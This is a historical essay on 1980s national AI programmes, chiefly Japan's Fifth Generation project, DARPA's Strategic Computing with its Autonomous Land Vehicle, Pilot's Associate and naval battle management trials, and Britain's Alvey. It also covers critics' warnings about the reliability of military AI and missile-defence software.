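The praise in these letters is therefore weak evidence, but the criticisms are strong evidence because the writers had good reason to leave them out. Shapiro wrote that he and other supporters had hoped to see logic programming proved superior "beyond doubt" and commercial uses well on their way within ten years, and that neither had happened. ICOT's applications showed that the approach was practical, but not that it was better than any other. Gallaire wanted more work on applications before he would be fully optimistic. Clark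 believed ICOT's claims about its software, but described them as "as yet unproven in the eyes of the world outside Japan".

Stickel conceded that ICOT had "certainly failed to solve 'the AI problem'", but added that nobody else had either and that ICOT had contributed as much as other research centres. That is a respectable result for an institute that started with forty young engineers on loan, but far short of the decisive lead that Feigenbaum and McCorduck had predicted.

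Training researchers may have been the project's most useful result for Japan. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) thought an unusually high proportion of ICOT's researchers had earned doctorates from their work there, and noted that several had become professors at major Japanese universities. He had spent a year at ICOT on an American grant, and he admitted it was difficult to compare ICOT with other Japanese laboratories.

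### The real lead in chips

Americans who worried about Japan in 1983 did not yet have the evaluations of 1992, but they knew about Japan's success in memory chips, which was partly due to a research project that MITI had coordinated. Given that record, Japan's plan for computers deserved some attention even if its chance of success was small.

The argument works like insurance. Imagine that officials had given the Fifth Generation project a one in ten chance of a breakthrough that would cost American industry $20 billion. The expected loss would be

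0.1 × $20 billion = $2 billion.

A $1 billion programme would then be worth its price if it could prevent at least half of the damage, even though the breakthrough would probably never come. These figures are invented, but they show that a government could reasonably spend money on a threat it thought unlikely. That does not excuse telling Congress that the threat was likely. Legislators who are told that the chance is one in ten may choose to fund a smaller programme, or a different kind, and Cooper did not give them that choice.

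The kind of insurance matters because chips and AI carried different risks. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) propose that governments judge how strategic a technology is by multiplying its importance, the extent to which companies and armed services neglect its wider benefits or risks, and the extent to which those effects stay within one country. A technology that scores close to zero on any one of these is therefore not very strategic, however high it scores on the other two.

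Integrated circuits score well on all three. Weapons and whole industries depended on them, no individual buyer had much reason to protect the national supply, and if production became concentrated in one country, its government could cut others off. Ding and Dafoe compare this kind of dependence to Germany's in the First World War, when the British navy blocked the Chilean nitrates it needed for explosives. The Pentagon feared something similar with chips. It was already funding a programme to develop very fast circuits for military use, and later in the decade it helped fund SemaTech, a consortium of American chip manufacturers.

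ICOT's research scores poorly on the third count. Its researchers published their results, foreigners worked in its laboratories, and in 1992 MITI decided to make the software free to anyone. If ICOT had made a major discovery about machine reasoning, American researchers would probably have read about it fairly soon. Ding and Dafoe find that American officials repeatedly misjudged which technologies were strategic during the rivalry with Japan. Treating Japan's lead in memory chips as evidence of a coming lead in AI looks like a mistake of this kind.

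Japanese companies might still have had an advantage in turning basic research into commercial products. At the 1981 conference a Japanese telephone engineer named Toda estimated that this would take more than ten times as much effort as the research itself, and Japanese manufacturers excelled at that sort of work. They were also quick to adopt existing AI. Feigenbaum led a panel, paid for partly by DARPA, that studied the use of expert systems in Japan and reported in 1993. "Companies just do it without endless analysis and discussion," he said when he presented its findings the next year, according to the Stanford University News Service.

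The evidence is fairly conclusive that Japan was not ahead in AI research overall. DARPA's leaders found it behind in the early 1980s, and ten years later even ICOT's supporters claimed a lead only in parallel logic programming, a field in which few people outside the research community were competing. ICOT's record doesn't show how strong Japan's hardware industry was, because the companies that lent it engineers continued to make memory chips, conventional computers and supercomputers throughout the decade, and their success in those markets never depended on machines that could reason.

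## Did rivalry change the research or only its budget?

The alarm about Japan could change Western research even though Japan was not ahead. It might only have raised budgets, letting computer scientists do more of what they already wanted to do, or the money might have come with conditions that changed the work. These possibilities are easiest to tell apart in the Strategic Computing programme, because DARPA's staff wrote three main drafts of its plan in thirteen months while its sponsors pressed for changes.

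The new wording in the drafts may not reflect new research, because DARPA's computing office had long helped its favoured university laboratories describe their work in terms Congress wanted to hear. It sometimes rewrote their budget requests, and it moved some existing projects onto Strategic Computing money. The drafts therefore need checking against what engineers later did, and the best record of that comes from the Autonomous Land Vehicle, the driverless vehicle DARPA planned for the Army.

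### Three drafts in thirteen months

In September 1982, Kahn proposed funding microelectronics, supercomputers and AI, each on its own merits. He sorted sixteen AI topics by how soon he expected them to be ready. Programs that let people question a database in ordinary English were in the first group, speech understanding in the second and image understanding in the third. He expected most military systems to come afterwards, with only one or two getting properly under way within six years.

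In the May 1983 draft, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the rival, although Kahn still described the programme as "a fifth generation activity". He cut the AI topics to twelve and added a second phase for three military systems: a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and a driverless underwater vehicle. An April version, *DARPA Program in Strategic Computing and Survivability* (1983), survives in Feigenbaum's papers, in a folder from a DARPA contractors' meeting at Monterey. Researchers who stood to receive the money apparently had the proposal before Cooper had decided what to promise in it.

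Conway's team reversed the argument in October. Kahn had reasoned upwards from chips to computers to AI programs, for which the armed forces would find uses. The team's plan started with the applications, which would determine the AI functions researchers developed. Those functions would determine the design of the computers, and the computers would determine what the chips had to do. DARPA called this "pulling" the technology. The team named four AI fields and the applications that would drive them: the land vehicle for vision, the pilot's associate for speech, naval battle management for natural language, and all three for expert systems. The main text named neither Japan nor the Soviet Union, but it promised a defence against "massed forces", which in 1983 meant Soviet forces.

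| | September 1982 | May 1983 | October 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | Japan | Soviet Union | Unnamed "massed forces" |
| Length | Six years | Ten years, in two phases | Ten years |
| AI topics | 16 | 12 | 4 at first, about 12 eventually |
| Military applications | One or two likely to get under way | Three, mainly in the second phase | Three, from the first year |
| Cost | $648–730 million | $689 million for the first phase | About $600 million for the first five years |

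The drop to four AI topics was smaller than it looks. Conway's team wanted about a dozen AI functions eventually and chose to start with the four that seemed ready, much as Kahn had sorted his sixteen. The budget changed even less. The sums for the first three years are below, each with its share of that year's total.

| | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military applications | $6m (12%) | $15m (16%) | $27m (18%) |
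| Technology base | $26m (52%) | $50m (53%) | $83m (55%) |
| Shared facilities | $16m (32%) | $27m (28%) | $36m (24%) |
| Programme support | $2m (4%) | $3m (3%) | $4m (3%) |

Over the three years the applications would receive $48 million out of $295 million, or 16 per cent. In May Kahn had given them $130.5 million of the $689 million for the first phase, or 19 per cent. The figures cover different periods, and DARPA expected spending on applications to climb quickly in the late 1980s. Still, although the applications had become the main argument for the program, five-sixths of the early money went elsewhere.

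The targets changed more between May and October. In May, Kahn set dates for faster machines. Signal-processing computers would go from at most 50 million operations a second to a billion in 1986 and a trillion in 1990, and parallel machines would go from a few tens of processors to 1,000 in 1987. His goals for speech and for recognising military equipment had no dates, but by October the AI goals had dates too. A program would recognise 100 words from one familiar speaker in 1986 and sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary, whoever was speaking, in 1992. Vision programs would progress from simple terrain with crude objects in 1986 to reconnaissance in changing surroundings in 1992. McCarthy objected to scheduling discoveries like these.

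DARPA was answering the Japanese project without copying its method, and only a little of the plan's technical content came from Japan. The May draft set a target of 100 million inferences a second for logic machines by 1990 and included a study of a parallel design that the Japanese had recently taken up. By October, logical inference was one of six suggested components for an AI computer, and the planners expected programmers to work mainly in versions of Lisp, the usual language of American AI.

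### The dispute between Kahn and Cooper

Kahn and Cooper agreed that the country needed the research and that it would produce military benefits, but they disagreed about how much anyone could promise beforehand. Under the system Kahn knew, strong laboratories sent DARPA a budget each year and the agency supported them more or less steadily. Cooper wanted to know why the programme should cost $700 million rather than $600 million, and what the extra $100 million would buy. Kahn thought nobody could answer that honestly until the research was done.

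Cooper had directed NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, and Kahn's colleagues suspected he wanted to run AI like the moon landings, a model McCarthy also rejected. Kahn had the better account of how research proceeds, but Cooper's question exposed a gap in it. If researchers cannot say what they should have achieved by a given date, their sponsor has no obvious way to decide when to stop funding a failing idea.

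The May draft included a diagram for each man. Kahn's was a pyramid with no dates, and the other, on the next page, was a timeline running from definition through testing to demonstration. Roland and Shiman argue that the diagrams described two incompatible programmes, and that researchers could believe in the first programme while Congress funded the second.

When Kahn returned from hospital and read the version Conway's team had written, he found it "punchy" and "inflammatory". Cooper liked it but wanted timelines, which Conway lacked the expertise to supply. Kahn agreed to provide them if the document carried no author's name. He asked specialists around the country where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough money, and told them to be ambitious without promising the impossible. The published timelines came with a warning that they might be revised.

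The October plan created a practical problem that neither man solved. DARPA would start the applications and the research at the same time, so a contractor designing a vehicle in 1984 would need a vision program and a computer years before the researchers could deliver them. According to a July 1983 version of the plan, success depended on "technological breakthroughs". The contractor could wait for these breakthroughs or build with technology already on sale.

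### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Kahn had chosen an underwater vehicle partly because it would meet few obstacles and no difficult ground. But the Navy already had secret research on underwater navigation, so DARPA moved the project onto land and offered it to the Army. The reasons for the move had nothing to do with Japan or the state of AI, yet it made the vision problem far harder. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who helped define the applications, wanted the vehicle to walk on legs, but his colleagues persuaded him to use wheels.

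DARPA's planners knew how far they had to go. They described a university robot that crept down a corridor and computed for 15 minutes, or 900 seconds, after every metre. The Army's vehicle was to reach 60 kilometres an hour, which is 16.7 metres a second. To keep up, its computers would have to analyse the scene

16.7 × 900 ≈ 15,000

times as fast, and open country is more complicated than a corridor. The planners hoped to close most of this gap with parallel computers that nobody had yet built, and these had to fit into 15 cubic feet at most and use less power than an electric kettle.

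Kelly and Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, asked experienced vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable. Kelly thought their answers too cautious. "I took those numbers," he recalled, "and sort of added twenty percent to them." The researchers objected strongly, and they compromised on milestones that Kelly considered too easy and the researchers too hard. Kelly had deliberately pushed for difficult targets because he believed they would pull the research along.

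In August 1984 DARPA gave the aerospace company Martin Marietta $10.6 million to build the vehicle over three and a half years. The vision research meant to supply the vehicle started later, because DARPA funded it through separate contracts with universities and companies, and those contracts took longer to arrange. Carnegie Mellon University received its contract in January 1985, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in August 1985, and three others in 1986.

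Late in 1984 DARPA added an extra demonstration for May 1985, six months before the first one on the schedule. Roland and Shiman suggest that the agency may have wanted it to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. Martin Marietta had no time for experiments and bought most of its components ready-made. It put them in a white fibreglass shell on eight wheels, ten feet high and fourteen feet long. The vehicle steered itself in four steps:

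1. A video camera took a picture of the road, and a program from the University of Maryland found the road's edges.
2. From the edges, the program calculated a line of points along the middle of the road.
3. A second program compared these points with earlier ones and drew a path through them. If the points looked wrong or failed to arrive, it could invent a stretch of road from stored data.
4. A third program compared the path with the vehicle's measured position and worked the steering and brakes.

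The course was a fairly straight kilometre of paved road near Denver, and the rules let the vehicle drive blind for up to a quarter of it. The vehicle covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, 870 of those metres under visual control. Its average speed was about 3.5 kilometres an hour, slower than most people walk, but DARPA claimed that this was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. In November 1985 the vehicle passed a harder test, with a sharp curve, a turn at a junction and no blind driving, although its behaviour was often erratic.

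### Passing the next test

Martin Marietta's engineers found that the same program could work one day and fail the next. It relied on the contrast between the road and its surroundings, which many things disturbed. Heavy vehicles tracked dirt from the verge onto the pavement, and trees cast shadows across it. In autumn the low sun glittered on polished pebbles in the tarmac, and repairs after the harsh Colorado winters left dark patches of asphalt. The program could mistake any of these for the edge of the road, though a driver would ignore them.

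The Maryland researchers tried one method after another. Their first worked in the laboratory, but on the test track it sometimes produced a road that folded back underneath itself. They replaced it with a "flat-earth" method, which ran quickly because it assumed that the ground was perfectly level. On uneven ground, this assumption could put the edge of the road in the wrong place. Suppose the camera is 3 metres up and sees the edge along a line that drops 1 metre for every 10 metres forward. On level ground, this line meets the road 30 metres ahead. If the road rises by 1 metre, the line meets it after only 20 metres, but the program still puts the edge at 30.

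A third method allowed for hills but failed on curves. A fourth could handle both but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers, so the team postponed it. Because another demonstration was always a few months away, Martin Marietta chose whatever method would pass it. An observer from BDM, a company that supported DARPA's managers, worried that Martin Marietta was using the flat-earth method to cut corners. Another contractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads and could not be tested even in a car park.

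DARPA had also wanted the vehicle to serve as a shared laboratory where university researchers could try out risky ideas, but they seldom got the chance. Before the demonstration of June 1986, the staff ran more than 400 tests in two months, which left little time for anyone else's experiments. Most of the researchers worked far from Denver and could not easily send their programs there, because Martin Marietta's computers used a different operating system and were not connected to DARPA's network. Chuck Thorpe, who led the road-following work at Carnegie Mellon, feared that DARPA would sacrifice the programme's scientific goals to "engineering and demos".

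### Carnegie Mellon's van

In May 1985, with Ohlander's support, Carnegie Mellon offered to build its own vehicles from Chevrolet vans. It asked for less than $1.2 million for the first two and $265,000 for each additional van, which other universities could use. Kelly resisted because the vans might take money and attention from his own project. Budget cuts in 1986 left Carnegie Mellon with a single van, which it called Navlab.

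Navlab had no public deadlines. In its early tests it moved at ten centimetres a second, a tenth of the speed of Martin Marietta's first demonstration, and the researchers rode inside with their computers. They sought out bad light and complicated ground. By November 1986 they could show DARPA officials a system that followed roads through a Pittsburgh park. Navlab's successor, an Army vehicle that they converted in the early 1990s, reached 62 miles an hour on a highway. It used neural networks, programs that learn from examples, which Strategic Computing's managers had given little weight.

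This comparison favours Carnegie Mellon too much if it rests on price and speed alone. The first phase of the Martin Marietta project cost over $13 million, but that paid for a test site and a full engineering team, while Carnegie Mellon's researchers had separate contracts for their vision work. Carnegie Mellon's fast runs came years later, with better computers, on a highway rather than in open country. The university did not find the general-purpose vision program DARPA wanted either, and its researchers still said in 1991 that no single system could handle every kind of road. The demonstrations cannot have caused that failure, since Navlab never faced them, but they are why Martin Marietta's engineers learned less from their own failures than they might have.

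The arrangement also improved with time. Martin Marietta's engineers became eager for help once they realised how hard their task was, and in 1986 Carnegie Mellon began sending them programs for planning paths and detecting obstacles. In the summer of 1987, using software from the Hughes laboratory, Martin Marietta's vehicle became the first to drive itself off-road on a route it had worked out from a digital map and its own sensors, avoiding gullies, bushes and outcrops of rock. In November it reached 20 kilometres an hour on the road, the target for that year and a third of the final goal.

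The next day a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met in Denver to review the project. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised the engineers but called the programme "too much demo-driven" and said the engineers spent much of their time looking for existing techniques. DARPA dropped the milestones and offered the vehicle to researchers as a laboratory, but few of them now wanted it. The Army had never asked for a robot vehicle and showed little interest in this one. One officer complained that it was an easy target because it was big, slow and white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

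### Japan or Washington?

Cooper, Congress and the Reagan defence build-up could explain the applications and their deadlines without competition from Japan. The order of the drafts supports this explanation. Japan was most prominent in September 1982, when Kahn was promising the fewest military systems, and it dropped out of the argument as Cooper's applications were added. If fear of Japan had produced the applications, Japan should have become more prominent as they increased. Cooper still cited Japan in private talks with members of Congress, so its absence from the later drafts does not mean that it had stopped mattering. But he seems to have used Japan to justify the spending, while relying on the armed forces to show what it would buy.

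The demand for milestones also predated the Fifth Generation project, since Cooper's questions to Kahn closely resembled those Heilmeier had asked in the mid-1970s. Before the plan was finished, Cooper discussed it with influential members of Congress, who liked the idea but warned him that a request for $600 million or more would need to offer clear benefits. He then chose one application for each of the armed services. Alic, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the three as "intended to appeal to the military services", which is an ordinary way for an agency to win support for its budget.

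The Soviet Union influenced the research as a military rival, not as a competitor in AI. Kahn turned to gallium arsenide chips in May 1983 with nuclear war in mind. Conway's team justified intelligent weapons by the need to hold off larger armies. The United States wanted intelligent machines to offset the Soviet Union's advantage in tanks.

DeLauer complicates this division because he connected the two concerns. He worried about Japan's Fifth Generation project and also had the Defense Science Board look for military uses of the new computers. But the board's study had little effect on the choice, because Brooks and Everett wrote their dissents after the programme had begun.

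The Good Science Project, an American group concerned with science funding, takes a kinder view of Cooper. It judges that Washington would not have accepted Kahn's version, and that both men had good points. Its main example is the pilot's associate, which originated in the same way as the land vehicle but had a customer that wanted it. Air Force engineers planned most of the work, and experienced flight crews commented on each prototype. The two lead contractors offered to pay half the costs because they hoped to win the contract for a new fighter. In March 1988, Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve and replanned a mission in a simulated flight. It needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flying, but the developers had expected it to be slow at that stage and were counting on faster computers.

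The pilot's associate never entered service, but its progress suggests that military applications did not have to distort research. The land vehicle suffered because it combined hard public deadlines with an unsolved scientific problem, and the Army had not asked for it. Kelly invited reporters to watch the vehicle run, so a failure would have embarrassed the whole programme. Nothing in the Japanese project required such a demonstration, since ICOT had no vehicle.

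### Japan's gamble and Britain's consortia

Japan made its largest technical commitment, to logic programming, before any Western programme existed. According to Hewitt, logic programming served MITI's wish to stop copying the United States, so national ambition influenced the choice of method more directly than it ever did at DARPA. Enthusiasts had also persuaded ICOT's planners that logic programming could serve as a basis for all computing. ICOT later changed languages, which showed that the planners had committed themselves before they knew which form of logic programming would work on parallel machines.

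Britain responded to the same Japanese announcement as the United States but organised its research differently. The Alvey committee outlined four fields but did not call for a vehicle, associate or other machine to be ready by a certain date. Brian Oakley, a former head of the Science Research Council who directed the programme until 1987, appointed a director for each field, who then looked for a strategy to fit it. According to Ostler, Oakley ignored companies' comments on the plan, and most of the technical guidance came from other researchers' opinions of each proposal. Oakley later admitted that one of the fields, the interface between people and machines, was "something of a ragbag".

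Alvey's emphasis on pre-competitive research favoured general tools and techniques over products, and it spared researchers the sort of public test that Martin Marietta faced. That emphasis also made it harder to tell whether a project had succeeded, because nobody had said what the project should be able to do.

Britain also feared Japanese competition, but it copied Japan's collaborative methods rather than demanding dramatic machines by fixed dates. The two countries differed in many other respects, and Alvey had far less money to justify. Still, the contrast is further evidence that the demand for DARPA's demonstrations came from Washington and not from fear of Japan alone.

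Rivalry still influenced Alvey's choices, and not always for the better. The programme equipped many of its researchers with the Series 63, a new and untried computer from the British company GEC. Ostler can find no reason for the purchase except patriotism, and Oakley called it "an expensive mistake". The AI researchers suffered more from this choice than the software engineers. Oakley excluded database research on the grounds that Britain had few companies to sell the results. He also came to think he had given too much money to chips and too little to software for designing them. An official who cared only about good research might also have overspent on chips, but would probably not have bought the Series 63.

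Ostler doubts that Alvey made British electronics companies less dependent on public money, since the government had paid for most of their research for years. He thinks the state's £200 million may have shifted that research towards information technology.

### Separating the causes

Some changes would be hard to explain without international competition. British companies that had kept their research to themselves began sharing it because officials admired how the Japanese did so. ICOT chose a method that set it apart from the Americans. Conway's team gave much of the work to industry, partly to limit the "leakage" of results to foreign companies, although it also wanted to avoid draining universities of staff.

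The three service applications, the dates for AI and the extra demonstration of 1985 helped sell the programme, and DARPA would have needed something like them for any request of that size. But that need came partly from the rivalry. Congress was willing to consider hundreds of millions of dollars partly because of Japan, and it wanted specific promises in return because the sum was so large. A smaller programme with no Japanese rival might have been funded on vaguer promises, as DARPA's computing research was for much of the 1960s.

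AI's prominence had two causes that nobody can now separate. Kahn believed the field was ready before he could point to a foreign competitor, and he might have put it near the centre of any large programme. But Japan's plan made AI respectable and gave Cooper a reason to tell Congress in June 1983 that ordinary supercomputers, built for arithmetic, were not what the armed forces needed.

DARPA could have paid for several years of vision research before it hired anyone to build a vehicle, and Martin Marietta would then have started with something better than the flat-earth method. DARPA hurried partly because it feared falling behind Japan and partly because Congress votes money a year at a time. Cooper could not be sure that the members who were alarmed in 1983 would still be alarmed in 1986.

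## What the American and Japanese programmes did about the warnings

DARPA signed contracts for its applications before researchers had resolved the doubts about them, so any safeguards had to come from its original plan or from the people who tested the systems. The plan came out in October 1983, before Brooks and Everett wrote their dissents or CPSR published its case against the programme, so it is a good guide to how much DARPA's staff worried about reliability before outsiders pressed them.

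### Reliability in DARPA's plan

DARPA's October 1983 plan did include testing. Combat pilots would try each version of the pilot's associate in a simulator and later in research aircraft. The agency would then compare pilots flying with and without it in mock combat over instrumented ranges. This is a sensible test because it measures whether the machine improves on an unaided pilot, not whether it is perfect. If the opposing pilots could improvise, the test would also include some situations the programmers had not foreseen. But a few dozen mock fights can reveal only fairly common failures.

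For the applications as a whole, the planners said only that DARPA would use the armed services' existing methods and criteria. They set no overall limit on how often a system could fail. The only accuracy figure in the main chapters is at least 95 per cent, for a program that would sort written reports, store the key events and find them again. If a ship received 200 reports a day, the program could mishandle ten and still meet the target. The planners did not distinguish between losing a weather report and losing a warning of attack.

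The targets for speech specified the size of the vocabulary and the level of noise, but not how often the machine could mishear. This is a serious omission, because small error rates add up. The Good Science Project reports that by 1987 a program at Carnegie Mellon could recognise 1,000 words with an accuracy of over 90 per cent. If a program gets nine words in ten right, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it hears every word of a ten-word order correctly is

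0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or about one in three.

The planners wrote that machines controlling autonomous vehicles would need "high reliability", with spare components to suit each use. Spare components protect a vehicle when a chip fails, but not when every copy of a program contains the same mistaken assumption.

Some of the planned features would have made testing harder. The Navy's battle management system was to revise its own rules after each phase of an engagement, so by the second day officers would have been relying on a program that nobody had tested in that form. Pilot's associates were to pass some of what they learned to one another automatically, so both useful and mistaken lessons about enemy tactics could have spread through a squadron.

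The plan contains no general limit on use, and it lists weapons delivery among the possible missions of a driverless land vehicle. It acknowledges that commanders were worried about what autonomous systems would do as peace turned to war, when the rules on opening fire might change quickly. It offers no rule to address that worry and treats it as one more reason to build computers that could adapt.

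### What became of the dissents

Brooks and Everett had the best chance of changing the programme because they were advising the Pentagon from within. Everett sent his letter to Lederberg, the chairman of the task force, on 5 March 1984. Brooks sent his on 22 May, the day before the task force briefed the full Defense Science Board. DARPA still had time to reconsider the land vehicle, the application Brooks doubted most, because it did not hire Martin Marietta to build it until August.

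The published report came too late to affect the decision to fund Strategic Computing. It is dated 8 December 1984, exactly a year after Reagan signed the act that paid for the programme. Roland and Shiman describe the dissents as muted objections, buried in a report about a "fait accompli".

The Defense Science Board task force was not entirely independent of DARPA, which had requested the study, according to the task force's minutes. Lederberg told the members to take DARPA's programme into account, but added that any applications they recommended should stand on their own merits.

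In his covering letter to the Defense Science Board report, Lederberg wrote that some members feared optimistic forecasts would distort what the Pentagon bought over the next decade. The members still disagreed about whether autonomous vehicles would be useful in combat at all, and Lederberg suggested studying each type separately. Charles Fowler, the board's chairman, recommended the report to DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, and advised him to read at least several of the signed appendices.

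The list of actions attached to the report shows little sign of the dissents. The task force asked DARPA to develop programming languages for parallel machines and procedures for evaluating proposed applications, and called for expert systems that could read text and help write software. Nothing on the list would have slowed the timetable, set a measure of reliability or reopened the choice of the land vehicle. Brooks had slightly more success with his argument for small computers, because the task force urged the services to make more use of the microprocessors already on sale.

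The task force advised DARPA to develop those applications in which one of the armed services was actively involved, advice that could have had a large effect. The Air Force and Navy were soon helping to pay for theirs. The land vehicle was the obvious application to drop by this standard, because the Army had never asked for it, but DARPA kept it going for more than three years.

### How the Pentagon reacted to CPSR

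CPSR had less access than the Defense Science Board. Finn and DuPont explain that its non-profit status barred it from lobbying for particular laws, so it concentrated on educating the public and other computer scientists. The head of DARPA, Cooper, did reply to Ornstein, Smith and Suchman's assessment in the Communications of the ACM in March 1985, and Ornstein and two other critics responded in August. Jacky, himself a critic of the programme, calls the replies of its defenders in the Defense Department "blustering".

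Roland and Shiman conclude that CPSR's opposition increased the programme's credibility in the Pentagon. Critics warned that DARPA was building "killer robots". Officers also saw fighting machines in the plans, but they approved of them.

The evidence for this is thin. Roland and Shiman cite a single 1994 interview with Lynn Conway, who had helped write and sell the plan. She was well placed to hear what officers said, but she also had reason to remember the opposition as harmless. Her account is still plausible, because CPSR was making two conflicting arguments. Its warning that the machines would be unreliable gave officers a reason to be cautious, but its warning that they would be deadly implied that they would work.

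CPSR did not persuade most of its profession to refuse the new money. Roland and Shiman call Strategic Computing "a gift horse whose teeth most researchers were loath to inspect". They add that concern about the programme faded as its separation from SDI became clearer.

### Trials of the Pilot's Associate

The Air Force's engineers ran into several of the problems the critics had described. Early studies divided the Pilot's Associate into five expert systems, which would plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess the situation, recommend tactics and communicate with the pilot. In 1986 DARPA gave Lockheed $13.2 million to develop a version for air-to-air combat and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million for one to help attack ground targets.

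DARPA had specified that the associate would assist the pilot, not replace him. It could act alone only in ways the pilot had arranged beforehand, such as adjusting the controls if gunfire damaged a wing. In the simulated flight of March 1988, Lockheed's version advised the pilot on how to evade an attack and released flares, which draw heat-seeking missiles away. Releasing flares suits automation because a second's delay can be fatal and a mistaken release does little harm. The pilot would keep the decision to shoot, and "Fire!" was one of only about fifty spoken commands planned for the system.

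The five expert systems also sometimes gave the pilot contradictory advice, because each had its own objective. For example, one might recommend a hard turn to escape a missile while another recommended flying gently to protect a damaged wing. Lockheed's engineers devised a "plan and goal graph", which inferred what the pilot was trying to do and selected advice to match. This made the advice more coherent, but the system could now also make mistakes about the pilot's intentions.

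A second demonstration, in November 1989, showed the system reasoning from imperfect sensor data. The Air Force then tried to prepare it for real missions, hoping to have it in aircraft within three years. By about 1991 it was clear that this would not happen. The software could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where they would leave the aircraft relative to one another. Smith had warned that computer models were least trustworthy where events depended on human intentions, and these manoeuvres are chosen by a human opponent.

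In a 1991 paper quoted by the Good Science Project, the project's Air Force managers, Major Carl Lizza and Captain Sheila Banks, wrote that they lacked methods for reasoning under uncertainty and for modelling pilots. They also lacked techniques for verifying and validating systems built from expert knowledge, which they said was "quickly becoming a program issue". Verification means checking that a program meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. Parnas had argued in 1985 that the behaviour of expert systems was hard to predict, and six years later the managers of one of the most advanced expert systems were reporting that they lacked ways to check it.

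The Air Force's Pilot's Associate could not yet do part of its job, and the shortage of ways to check it was one of several difficulties. That does not mean that anyone cancelled it because it was unsafe.

### Battle management at Pearl Harbor

The Navy had much better results, largely because it began trials early and where mistakes could do no harm. DARPA divided battle management into three projects, one for the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, one for a group of ships around an aircraft carrier, and one for the Army and Air Force.

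In 1985 the developers installed their computers in a room near the operational headquarters at Pearl Harbor. The computers received the same data as the headquarters, but the developers kept them isolated so they could not affect real operations. Experienced officers and technicians used the programs under working conditions and told the developers what was wrong. The first of five expert systems arrived for testing in June 1986. It monitored the state of the fleet's ships, and the Navy put it into regular use while the others were still being tested.

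By 1987 the staff could do in 90 minutes some planning that had previously taken 15 hours, but this doesn't show whether the plans were any better. The Good Science Project credits the system with the "computational reliability that comes with using a computer" and gives no count of errors before and after. Although a computer avoids slips in arithmetic, it can also apply a bad rule consistently, and an officer reviewing 90 minutes of work may look less closely than one who has spent 15 hours on the problem.

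The carrier version went to sea in early 1986 for fleet exercises, and later that year the Navy took an improved version on a six-month tour. It still could not keep up with events in real time. It was also hard to test properly, because many of the Carnegie Mellon researchers working on it had no security clearance and could not see the Navy's data. They invented data that they hoped would look realistic, handed over a new version twice a year and waited to hear how it had worked. According to the Good Science Project, it worked well enough. But the invented data contained only what the researchers had thought of, so the laboratory tests could not reveal the most important surprises.

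The live data at Pearl Harbor largely met this objection. Smith had argued that designers usually learn whether their model fits the world by putting a system into service, and an isolated copy let the Navy do so safely. This was probably the best practical answer anyone in Strategic Computing gave the critics, although the developers seem to have adopted it to get quick feedback from their users and not in response to CPSR. Some doubt remained because the fleet was at peace, so officers could not see how the programs would perform when an enemy was trying to deceive them.

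### Why people stayed in control

Under DARPA's plan, the battle management system would explain the reasons for its suggestions, and it would write and send orders only after the commander had chosen among them. The Pilot's Associate was also an adviser from the start. In both projects, DARPA had therefore given people the main decisions before any trials took place, not in response to failed trials of autonomy.

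The planners decided how much authority to give a machine according to the job rather than on principle, and mostly by how quickly someone had to act and whether a person was there to do it. They complained that in unpredictable situations leaders would "often be forced to rely solely on their people", and saw this as a weakness of existing computers that better ones would correct. They wanted the land vehicle to find its own way and carry out its own reconnaissance, and they expected a missile defence to depend almost completely on automatic systems.

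The safeguard would have lasted as machines improved if commanders kept the final decision on principle. If they kept it only because the machines were not yet good enough, every successful trial would have been a reason to give some of it up. Strategic Computing ended before its managers had to choose whether to do so, since no system it produced was good enough to be trusted with an attack.

### Missile defence

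The Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned Cooper about automatic firing on 25 April 1984, at a hearing on SDI, not Strategic Computing. Senators Tsongas and Biden asked how long the United States would have to decide whether to fire at Soviet missiles just after launch, and whether anyone could realistically reach the president in that time.

Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical. When the senators persisted, he called Tsongas's argument spurious and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a "carnival". He made his remark that technology might prevent a president from making a mistake during this quarrel, and it may have reflected temper more than policy. The question was still fair, because DARPA's own plan had predicted that people would have little time to intervene. Cooper was also defending SDI, which he, like DeLauer, expected to fail. The White House had given it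 a separate office partly to protect it from such doubters in the Pentagon.

The hearing did not reassure CPSR. Its members came to share Biden's opinion of Cooper and did not want him in charge of Strategic Computing either.

Officials were divided over the software before Parnas resigned from SDI's computing panel. In an appendix to the Defense Science Board report, published six months earlier, William Perry, a future secretary of defence, and Duane Adams, a computing official at DARPA, rejected the argument that nobody could write a program good enough to control a missile shield.

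The Eastport Study Group continued after Parnas resigned from the panel. Contractors had been designing the weapons and sensors first and leaving the software until later. The panel told SDI's managers to start instead from a decentralised design, which it favoured because programmers could write and test the software for it. Parnas's resignation may have made this advice more urgent, but the panel was already studying the problem when he left.

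In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment gave a less hopeful answer in its report on SDI. It concluded that questions about the software's dependability would always remain, and it saw a significant probability that the shield would fail catastrophically the first time the country used it in a real war. It pointed out that systems like the telephone network, McCarthy's favourite example of a large program that worked, had become highly dependable only after long use and many corrections, but a missile shield would have no such period of use.

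This was close to what Parnas had said three years earlier, and it came from an office with no stake in the programme. The office could only advise, and SDI continued to receive money. The United States never built the shield that Reagan had described, but that alone does not show that the warnings about software were the reason.

### Errors and misuse in the Japanese programme

The American critics were responding to weapons, which were not among the goals of Japan's Fifth Generation project. Gaines, whose survey draws on the 1981 conference papers and ICOT's publications, expected military uses to be side effects of a project aimed at consumers. The passages he quotes from the conference are about making computers easier to use. Hajime Karatsu of the electronics company Matsushita told the delegates that people had always had to adapt to the machine, but that in future it would follow their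 orders. ICOT said its work was for "the benefit of all humankind".

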